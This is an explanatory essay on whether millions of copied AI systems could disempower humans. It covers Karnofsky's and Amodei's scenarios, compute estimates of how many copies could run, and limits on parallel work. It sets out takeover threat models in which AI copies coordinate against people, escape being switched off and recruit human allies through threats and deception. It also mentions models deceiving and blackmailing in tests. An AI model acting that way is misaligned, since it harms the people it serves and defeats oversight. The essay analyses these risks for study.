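# Could Copyable Superhuman AI Form Armies That Disempower Humans?

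## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Some writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that AI systems could one day overpower humanity by force of numbers. An AI system is software, so its owner can run as many copies as the available computers can hold. If one copy can do the work of a skilled engineer, officer or scientist, an owner with enough computers has millions of such workers. A population that large, acting together and able to use or build machines, might defeat human armies, or it might obey a few people who wanted to rule everyone else. The "armies" these writers have in mind include armed drones and robots, but also copies that never leave a data centre and work on research, hacking, trading and planning.

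The idea goes back at least to the early 2000s. Holden Karnofsky set it out at length in 2022, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, presented a new version in January 2026. Much of the debate concerns superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at most intellectual work, including planning and research. Karnofsky thinks less capable AI would be enough.

### Copying an AI system

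A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple calculating units joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A computer sets the weights during training by feeding the network enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and adjusting the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The report puts the cost of the resources for developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

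Training produces a file of weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them private and sell access. Running a model is called inference. A person asks a question or sets a task, and the computer uses the weights to work out a response. Each use costs a tiny fraction of what training cost. Karnofsky compares this to Microsoft Windows, which was enormously expensive to develop but costs a customer very little to run.

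In this debate, a copy is one running instance of a model. Thousands of copies can run from the same weights at once, with one drafting a contract while another tests a program. They start out identical but differ in their context, which is the instructions, documents and earlier steps each one works from. The copies that matter for an army are agents. These are models that developers have given tools, such as a browser, a terminal or a robot, and usually some form of memory, so that they can pursue a task over many steps with little supervision.

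Human soldiers and scientists take much longer to produce than copies of an AI. A recruit needs about eighteen years of upbringing and schooling and then months of military training, and a research scientist takes closer to thirty years. Each new person has to start almost from the beginning, and much of what an experienced general knows is lost when the general dies. In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, the economist Robin Hanson remarked that people "take decades to build" and need individual training, whereas one could train a single digital lawyer and then make a billion good lawyers. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that the owner of a digital mind can delete it and immediately replace it with a fully formed copy of the newest edition, while human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a baby.

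The saving comes from a simple division, which Hanson uses in the same interview to predict what copied workers would earn. Suppose that training costs *T*, and that the hardware and electricity for one copy cost *h*. With *N* copies, each one costs

*h* + *T*/*N*.

If training cost $500 million, each copy's share would be $500 with a million copies and $50 with ten million. A human army must pay the full *T* for every recruit. The hardware term *h* does not shrink as the number of copies grows, so computers and power limit how large the population can get.

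The formula also leaves out that copying multiplies a model's existing skills but adds no new ones. If a model cannot manage a supply convoy, running a million copies does not give it that ability, and every copy starts with the same blind spots.

### Bostrom and Hanson

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), written well before any such system existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed easy copying among the ways machine intelligence would differ from other technologies. He argued that once somebody has built the first artificial mind, another costs almost nothing apart from the hardware, and such minds could quickly exist in great numbers. He also noted that it might be more efficient to put all the computing power into one very powerful mind, a reservation that later versions of the argument tend to drop. It still matters because developers now get much of their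 improvement by letting a model compute for longer on each problem, as Bengio and colleagues describe. An owner with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to choose between running more copies and giving each copy more computing time.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the crowd version *collective superintelligence*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term reproduces his definition: a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. No single member has to be brilliant. He distinguished it from a mind that does what people do, only faster, and from a mind that can do things people cannot do at all. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, a collective is best at work that its members can split up and do in parallel, and duplicates of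 one digital mind might share goals because they are duplicates.

Hanson (2016) came to the subject through labour economics. In *The Age of Em*, he imagines that engineers scan human brains and run them as software, which he calls "ems". An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times to get "an army of workers". Each copy begins with the same memories and habits, then diverges as its experience differs. This army is a workforce, and the outcome Hanson foresees is mostly economic. Ems displace people from most jobs, and humans live comfortably at the edge of a society that ems run. He also expected ems to arrive while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human ability. The copyable workers that companies run in 2026 are trained models, not scanned brains. His reasoning about copying still applies to these models, but his confidence that the copies would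 be psychologically human does not.

### Karnofsky's case for numbers without genius

Bostrom's best-known worry was about a mind far more capable than any human's, whose "cognitive superpowers" would let it hack almost anything, manipulate people at will and invent decisive weapons. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, takes this argument seriously but thinks the danger does not depend on such powers. He argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could still defeat humanity because they could come to outnumber people and command more resources.

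Karnofsky begins with a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run many copies, which Karnofsky estimates at several hundred million. The copies earn money as programmers, scientists or traders, and the money pays for more hardware. Some of them research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. This growth continues until the AI population and its economy are comparable with humanity's. Karnofsky then asks the reader to imagine an equally large and fast-growing number of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks anybody would find this alarming, and that copies without bodies should worry us for the same reason.

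By "defeat" he means something literal. People would end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained.

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that humans, for some reason, keep designing AI systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. He leaves the question of why AI systems would want to do this to later essays. He defends this order by arguing that very few things could end civilisation if they "tried", so anyone who builds one ought to explain why it would be safe. That seems a fair argument for precaution, but it is not evidence that an attack will come.

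The argument also depends more on the assumption of coordination than a reader might notice. One natural objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, and each would hold the others in check. Karnofsky replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. This follows only if AI systems side with each other across company and national borders. If they don't, a large share of them would be helping to defend people, and comparing the totals would be a poor way to judge whether AI could disempower humans.

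### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, considers the AIs' ability and speed as well as their number. He asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when a new country appears, in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and who think ten times as fast as anyone else. The scenario represents what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would consist of millions of instances of one model, running on the computers that trained it and able to work on unrelated tasks or to collaborate as human colleagues would. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), covering the essay for *Fortune*, presented it as a call for American policymakers and the industry to recognize a national security threat.

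Amodei writes that such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Because its inhabitants are numerous, fast and brilliant, the thought experiment can't show how much of the danger comes from their numbers. Karnofsky's plainer version is more useful on that question. Amodei points out another weakness, which is that the inhabitants of a real country have human motives, whereas the copies could be anything from completely obedient to strange and alien.

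### The six links

Put together, these accounts depend on six claims, each of which has to hold for the conclusion to follow.

1. Many copies can run. There is enough hardware and electricity, or soon will be, for millions of capable copies at once.
2. Numbers add capability. A million copies can do things that a single copy cannot.
3. The copies act together, towards an aim of their own or one that somebody has given them.
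4. People cannot stop them. Nobody switches off or recaptures the computers in time.
5. They gain physical force or a substitute for it. This might mean weapons, robots and factories, or it might mean money, blackmail, control of other people's computer systems and human helpers.
6. They, or whoever commands them, use their strength to dominate.

Three of these claims are about what is possible: that many copies can run, that numbers add capability, and that software can acquire physical force. Researchers can study them through chip counts, experiments and factory output without knowing what any AI system would aim at. The claim that the strong will use their strength to dominate is about what is likely, so evidence on it has to come from how AI systems and people behave, including historical cases such as the Spanish conquests in the Americas. The remaining two claims involve both. Copies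 can exchange messages and divide up work, but whether they would combine against the people who run them is a separate question. Whether people could stop them depends on how capable the copies are and on whether people take precautions.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. A system needs both the capability to undermine control and a propensity to use that capability against human intentions. They add a third factor, the deployment setting, which covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do.

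A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than it seems when read as a story. If each of the six claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. With 95 per cent at each step it is about 74 per cent, and with 50 per cent it is under 2 per cent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the multiplication can make the argument look too weak if one treats the steps as independent. A much more capable system would be harder to stop, better at organising itself and quicker to obtain weapons, so several of the claims would become more likely together.

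Writers who take the danger seriously are more guarded about its likelihood than their scenarios suggest. Amodei rejects the view that AI systems could never turn on people, citing deception and blackmail by models in tests. He also rejects the view that training must produce power-seeking machines, which he considers a vague conceptual argument that people have mistaken for proof. He thinks the risk is real and has a "measurable probability", but he doesn't put a number on it. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but still recommended that governments keep monitoring the capabilities that would make such scenarios possible.

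### Who takes over, and whether there is a war

A takeover is the seizure of decisive power against the will of most people. AI systems might take over for themselves if they were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers and users did not intend. A few people might also take over using AI forces that obeyed them. Bostrom warned in 2003 that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only a small group, such as its creators. Amodei treats the two dangers separately, and he lists the Chinese Communist Party, democratic governments and AI companies like his own among those who might misuse AI to seize power.

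The difference matters for the six links. If a few people are in command, they supply both the wish to dominate and the reason the copies cooperate, so neither needs a separate explanation. Stopping the copies also becomes a different problem, because the person with access to the off switch may be the one giving the orders. A reliable method for making AI systems obedient would remove most of the danger from misaligned ones, but it would also help an aspiring dictator. In practice the two cases could overlap, since Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to recruit human allies through threats, deception and sincere offers.

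Disempowerment means a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, and defeat in war is only one way it could happen. Amodei doubts that AI would need a physical presence to exercise control. He suggests that surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without people ever having a clear moment to fight back.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could gradually and permanently lose their influence without a seizure of power, a hostile AI or a single dramatic advance in the technology. In this account, institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm needs workers and customers. As AI takes over more of the labour and thinking, institutions depend less on people, and the formal means people have of keeping them in check also weaken. Bengio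 and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for a related case, in which a society relies so heavily on AI for its decisions that human control fails.

This version still requires AI labour to be plentiful and useful, but it doesn't require weapons or a conspiracy among the copies, so evidence against a robot uprising does little to weaken it. It has its own critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two of the gradual accounts, one of them by Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies an assumption that such accounts share, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people steadily lose power.

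## How many copies could be run

The number of copies that can run at once comes from a simple division. If *C* is the inference capacity available and *c* is the capacity that one copy uses, then

*N* = *C*/*c*.

Researchers usually measure both in tokens. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. *C* is the number of tokens the available chips can produce each second, and *c* is the number one copy needs each second. A data centre that produces 35 million tokens a second can run a million copies if each writes 35 tokens a second.

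*C* depends on the number of chips, how much chip time the owner gives to inference instead of training and experiments, and the size of the model, since a larger model needs more arithmetic per token. *c* depends on the job. A copy that reasons at length before acting, or works very fast, uses more capacity than one that answers short questions at an ordinary pace.

### Why memory limits the count as well as arithmetic

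To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and then do arithmetic with them. Either step can be the slower one. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, so one pass through the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The rack needs a new pass for each token in a sequence, because every token depends on the one before.

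If the rack served only one copy, its arithmetic units would sit idle for most of that time. Operators avoid this by serving hundreds of copies together, so that a single pass through the weights yields the next token for all of them. Only copies of the same model can share a pass, because different models have different weights. Running many identical copies is therefore much cheaper than running the same number of different models.

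Copies cannot share their contexts so easily. Each copy keeps a cache of intermediate results for everything it has read so far, so that the chips don't have to work them out again. In Epoch AI's example, the cache takes about 265 megabytes for a context of 8,500 tokens, so the caches of roughly 1,800 copies would take up as much memory as the weights. The cache grows in proportion to the context, so at 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the caches of 120 copies would take up that much memory. Long contexts also need more arithmetic, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones.

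The number of copies depends heavily on the length of the input each one processes. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's stock of two Nvidia chips, the GB200 and GB300, could have produced at the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate was 20 billion output tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, and 500 million if each contained 128,000. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed a user will accept. At that speed, the same chips could run about 570 million copies of the same model with the shorter input, or about 14 million with the longer.

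Agents on long projects resemble the second case. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long sessions of this kind now dominate the traffic on commercial inference systems. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026). Most of the agents' tokens were text they were rereading, so the token total is a poor measure of how much work agents do, although the rereading still takes up memory.

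### Two older estimates

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies came from a calculation with no memory term at all. He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which offers a way of estimating how much computing it would take to train and to run an AI system able to transform the economy. His footnotes to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* give the steps:

1. Training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations.
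2. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second.
3. The computing used for training could therefore run copies for a combined 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of running time, or 300 million copies for a year each.

Karnofsky assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, which is early by the standards of Cotra's report. He set the running cost at a tenth of her central estimate, and the training run at about ten times what she expected to be affordable by then. Her central assumptions would have given even more copies, but later. He noted that his figure was over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

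The result is an amount of running time, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run about 300 million copies. If a larger cluster finished the training in 100 days, it could run more than a billion.

Karnofsky's estimate is so high mostly because he assumes a very large training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Karnofsky's calculation would turn that into about 160,000 copies running for a year, roughly 2,000 times fewer than his figure. His method is a sound way to show that training a model gives its owner enough computing power to run a great many copies, but his number assumes a training run far larger than any completed when he wrote.

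*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, has fewer copies but makes each one much faster. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. The copies would run mostly on chips specialised for inference and use only 6 per cent of the company's computing power. In thinking time, they would match 50 million people who never stop. The forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that people think at 600 words a minute. It depends on the supply of chips and on large gains in software efficiency by the end of 2027.

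### Seven million workers at one company

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to count how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run using GPT-5 and the hardware it already had. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI activity that matches one person's working day, counting only tasks the AI can do.

The researchers first estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI's models produced each day. One estimate started from hardware. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for inference. Because chips running a language model spend much of their time waiting, the researchers assumed that OpenAI got only 5 to 30 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, or about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed between 100 billion and 600 billion operations for each token, so the output would be between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens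 a day.

The other estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus another 25% for customers who reach the model through other software, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

Turning tokens into workers was harder, and here too the researchers tried two methods.

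- **By speed of thought.** People think at around 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
- **By tasks completed.** METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had recorded how long people take over various software tasks. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work. This gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

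The combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from converting a model's tokens into an equivalent amount of human thought, for which there is no single rate. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. The task-based method seems the better guide because it counts finished work, but METR's tasks cover only software.

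A third approach compares the hardware with a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, then 10^25 operations a day matches only about 100,000 brains. The post describes this as around 500 times smaller than the main estimate, but its own figures give a gap of 60 to 70 times. Cotra's central estimate for running a human-level system was also about 10^15 operations a second, so this approach is close to the method behind Karnofsky's number. But on 2025 hardware it gives the lowest count of all. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and a model may need far fewer or far more for the same work.

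Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million, but a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. If the owner set all of the copies to AI research, they would far outnumber the human researchers at the leading AI companies, which had only about 10,000 employees between them, including non-researchers.

### Hundreds of millions by the end of 2027

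A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarised an Epoch AI estimate of how many AI agents the world's hardware could run at once. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so the researchers took projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 they could equip. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run at once. They defined an agent as one continuous session of the kind of model that powers coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

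Li and Bye conclude that this hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of 2026. Running without a break, the agents would work as many hours a week as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times the roughly 40 hours of a full-time employee, which implies roughly 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

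The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient Chinese model. Those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound. These agents would be less capable, though perhaps not by much. The earlier June issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones.

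The range for leading models can be roughly checked against figures for the end of 2025, when the GB200 and GB300 chips could run about 14 million long-context copies of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI expects such capacity to grow 3.4 times a year, which would bring the number to about 160 million by the end of 2027, close to the top of the range. The two methods give the same order of magnitude, but their close agreement is partly luck. Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than the leading closed models, so the check overstates how many copies of those models could run. It also understates the number because the starting figure leaves out more than half of the world's computing power.

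Several things would make the real population smaller. Chips can't run until they are installed in a data centre with a power supply, and Li and Bye warn that construction could lag behind chip production. Their count also assumes that every chip runs agents, whereas companies use many of their chips for training and experiments. OpenAI used about 44 per cent of its computing power for inference in 2025. If the whole industry did the same, the range for leading models would fall to between 15 million and 73 million.

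The conversion into employees is also rough, because it counts an hour of an agent's time as an hour of a person's, regardless of how much work each gets done. An agent writing 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 tokens an hour. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work on METR's tasks. At those rates, an agent would do between about an eighth of an hour and an hour and a quarter of human work each hour. Newer models may need fewer tokens, and many agents run faster than 35 tokens a second. Li and Bye acknowledge that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies.

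The estimates published since 2022 therefore count different things, and it would be a mistake to read them as a single rising series.

| Source | Hardware | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | The chips used for one future training run | Copies running for a year each | About 300 million |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's computing power, end of 2027 | Copies at 50 times human speed | About 1 million |
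| Epoch AI, tokens | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | Human-equivalent workers | 7 million (400,000 to about 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, brain comparison | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | Human brains' worth of arithmetic | About 100,000 |
| Li and Bye, leading models | World memory shipments, 2025–2027 | Agents running at once | About 33 million to 167 million |
| Li and Bye, cheap model | World memory shipments, 2025–2027 | Agents running at once | About 1.9 billion |

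### Growth, and competition for the same chips

Any of these counts will soon be out of date, because total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

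These figures measure arithmetic, which is only part of what agents need. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication (Li 2026, *Inference Performance Index*). Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A population growing 4.6-fold a year doubles in less than six months, a rate no human army or workforce has ever been able to sustain for long.

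Better software adds to the growth. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The number of copies with a given ability can therefore grow much faster than the stock of chips. The number of copies of the best model grows more slowly, because developers spend part of the savings on larger models and longer reasoning.

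Most of this capacity already has customers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply. One sign of the shortage was that Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at busy times of day. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as exceeding supply. An owner who wanted to run tens of millions of copies for some other purpose would have to take chips from paying customers. A government or a determined company could do that, but it would lose a lot of revenue, and the customers would notice.

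The shortage may not last. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Even if developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, they would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The companies may therefore end up with more agents than customers want to hire. That would be bad for investors, and arguably also for safety, since idle chips are cheap to rent and using them would not interrupt work that anyone would miss.

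### Whose copies they would be

The worldwide totals describe a single population only if every AI system takes the same side. Karnofsky assumes this, but the first section gave reasons to doubt it. Many rival organisations control the chips, and the company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separates owners from users and estimates the computing power that five leading developers use.

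Chip design is more concentrated than chip use. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. The companies that train the best models use less of this power than their fame might suggest. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, including those used for training. The Decoder reported that the world had more than 15 million by January 2026, so OpenAI's share was around 7 per cent. If OpenAI stopped all training and turned away every customer, 7 per cent of the range for leading models in 2027 would give it between 2 million and 12 million agents.

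That is well short of Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses. By Li and Bye's figures, 50 million agents would need at least 30 per cent of all the AI hardware that the world's memory makers can supply from 2025 through 2027, and at the low end of the range even the whole supply would not be enough. A single company could reach 50 million sooner if models keep getting much cheaper to run, or if it gained control of a much larger share of the world's chips.

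AI computing power is shifting towards the leading developers. Epoch AI found that much of the world's supply lay outside these companies, but that OpenAI's was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both rates held for two years, OpenAI's share would rise from 7 per cent to about 13 per cent. Anthropic's computing power was probably growing even faster. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

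Computing capacity differs even more between states than between companies. The same list includes an estimate that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two sites are too few to establish how far apart the two countries are, but the comparison suggests that a Chinese population of copies would have to be smaller than an American one, or use models that need less computing power.

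### A running agent and a competent worker

All of these counts measure activity. A copy that spends eight hours on a useless report adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours on a good report, so the number of running agents can greatly exceed the number that could replace a competent person.

In an Epoch AI test in November 2026, Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from the organisation's work. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The test covers one small research organisation, and its tasks may suit AI systems better or worse than a bank's or an army's would. It is still useful evidence because the people judging the work knew what a good result looked like and had a use for it.

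A broader test, the Remote Labor Index, gives a similar result. Agents are given real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design, and human judges compare their work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent, running Fable 5, did work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the test first came out.

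Because the copies share the same blind spots, they tend to fail at the same kinds of work. The effective population may be close to the full 100 million agents on software or mathematics, but it is zero on a kind of project that the model cannot do. It would therefore be wrong to multiply 100 million by 15.8 per cent and conclude that the workforce is 16 million. Even on work the model can do, adding copies eventually brings diminishing returns.

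If AI copies had to fight or govern, the skills they lack could matter more than how many there are. But these gaps can close quickly, because a developer that trains a better model can upgrade every copy to it at once.

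## How much a million copies can do that one cannot

A million copies could watch a million security cameras, probe a million computers for weaknesses, or run a million small online shops with separate accounts, because no copy has to wait for another. Converting a large body of software to a new system is also easy to divide among copies, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Code can start hundreds of agents in one session to do it. In work like this, output rises almost in proportion to the number of copies until the cameras, targets or customers run out.

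Engineers developing a weapon have to design a prototype before they can build it, and they need test results before they know what to change. Extra workers can shorten some of these steps, but the steps still have to happen in order.

Extra copies help most in a search where a single success is enough. If each copy has an independent chance *q* of finding a way into a computer network, the chance that at least one of *N* copies succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With *q* at one in 100,000, a single copy will almost certainly fail, while a million copies will succeed more than 99.99 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the copies' chances are independent, but if the break-in requires a skill that the model lacks, every copy will fail.

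### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a fixed job. Suppose the copies can share out a fraction *p* of the job but have to do the rest in order. With *N* copies, the job goes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, and 95 of those days are work that can be divided among copies. A hundred copies would finish the divisible work in just under a day, but the other five days would remain, so the project would take about six days and go 16.8 times as fast. A million copies would finish the divisible work in about eight seconds, but the project would still take five days. Adding the other 999,900 copies therefore saves less than a day and raises the speed-up from 16.8 times to just under 20.

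An experiment by the cloud-software company SkyPilot came close to these proportions. A coding agent tried to improve the program that trains a small language model, using five-minute training runs. With 16 AI chips running experiments in parallel, the agent took about 8 hours to reach a result that would have taken about 72 hours with one experiment at a time. Under Amdahl's law, a ninefold gain from 16 chips means that about 95 per cent of the work was divisible, and that no number of chips could have made it more than about 19 times as fast. These figures are rough, because SkyPilot ran the parallel version only once and simulated the one-at-a-time version.

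The law assumes that the job stays the same size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how human effort scales in AI-assisted work, compares it with Gustafson's law of 1988, which starts from the observation that people with more computers take on bigger problems. An owner with a million copies could have them work on a thousand weapon designs side by side and pick the best, instead of trying to finish one weapon sooner. Working side by side does not help with inherently serial problems, in which each step needs the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives examples, including the simulation of some physical systems.

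### Speed against number

Making the copies think faster can shorten the sequential part of a job, which adding more copies cannot do. Suppose the five sequential days in the example are four days of thinking and one day of waiting for a physical test. A million copies that think 50 times as fast as ordinary ones, the speed that AI 2027 assumes, would do the four days of thinking in about two hours. The whole project would take about 26 hours instead of five days, and 24 of those hours would be spent waiting for the test.

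Running copies faster means running fewer of them. This doesn't help with watching cameras, since one copy working 50 times as fast covers about as much as 50 ordinary ones. It could be well worth doing for planning a campaign or working through a long proof. Neither faster copies nor more of them would speed up a chemical reaction or a test flight.

### Trammell's limit on research

Much of the fear of an AI army rests on what its researchers might invent. Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a larger research workforce may add less than economists' models assume. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same thing twice. Doubling the inputs to research may not double the knowledge produced, because two teams that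 write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge.

Extra researchers therefore help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks, coordinate the people or machines doing them, and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". In his model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology.

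His example is a robot factory whose owner wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of engineers will double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might later let them rebuild the factory much more quickly. But at any given moment, the existing tools determine how many engineers are worth having.

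More equipment also helps. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents each had their own physical robot, tested different ways of teaching it a task, and copied successful methods from one another. Larger groups found a reliable method much sooner. But each extra agent needed an extra robot, so the number of tests they could run at once depended on the supply of robots as well as copies.

Trammell's main concern is a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve AI software, the better software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips, and those researchers improve it again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. It concluded that this progress probably outpaces the growth in research effort needed to sustain it, so AI research could keep accelerating even without new chips.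 The report considered two obstacles, the limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model, and found plausible ways round both. Trammell objects that models of this kind let any number of researchers work usefully at once. He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the explosion happens as the usual models predict.
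- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the general frontier of technology, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in using them together. That history is a weak guide here because human workforces could not multiply within months. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring how far they get. Several recent experiments come close to this.

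### When small teams help and when they get in the way

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving both the same tools and total computing budget. On average the teams did no better than one agent, but the results varied widely. On financial analysis, the best team structure scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent, because one agent could read company filings while others followed the news and studied the firm's operations.

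On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and moved the blocks into place. A team with a manager sent one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, then used much of its computing on messages. The teams had at most four members and shared a fixed amount of computing, so each extra agent left less for the rest, which would not happen if the owner had idle chips to run it on.

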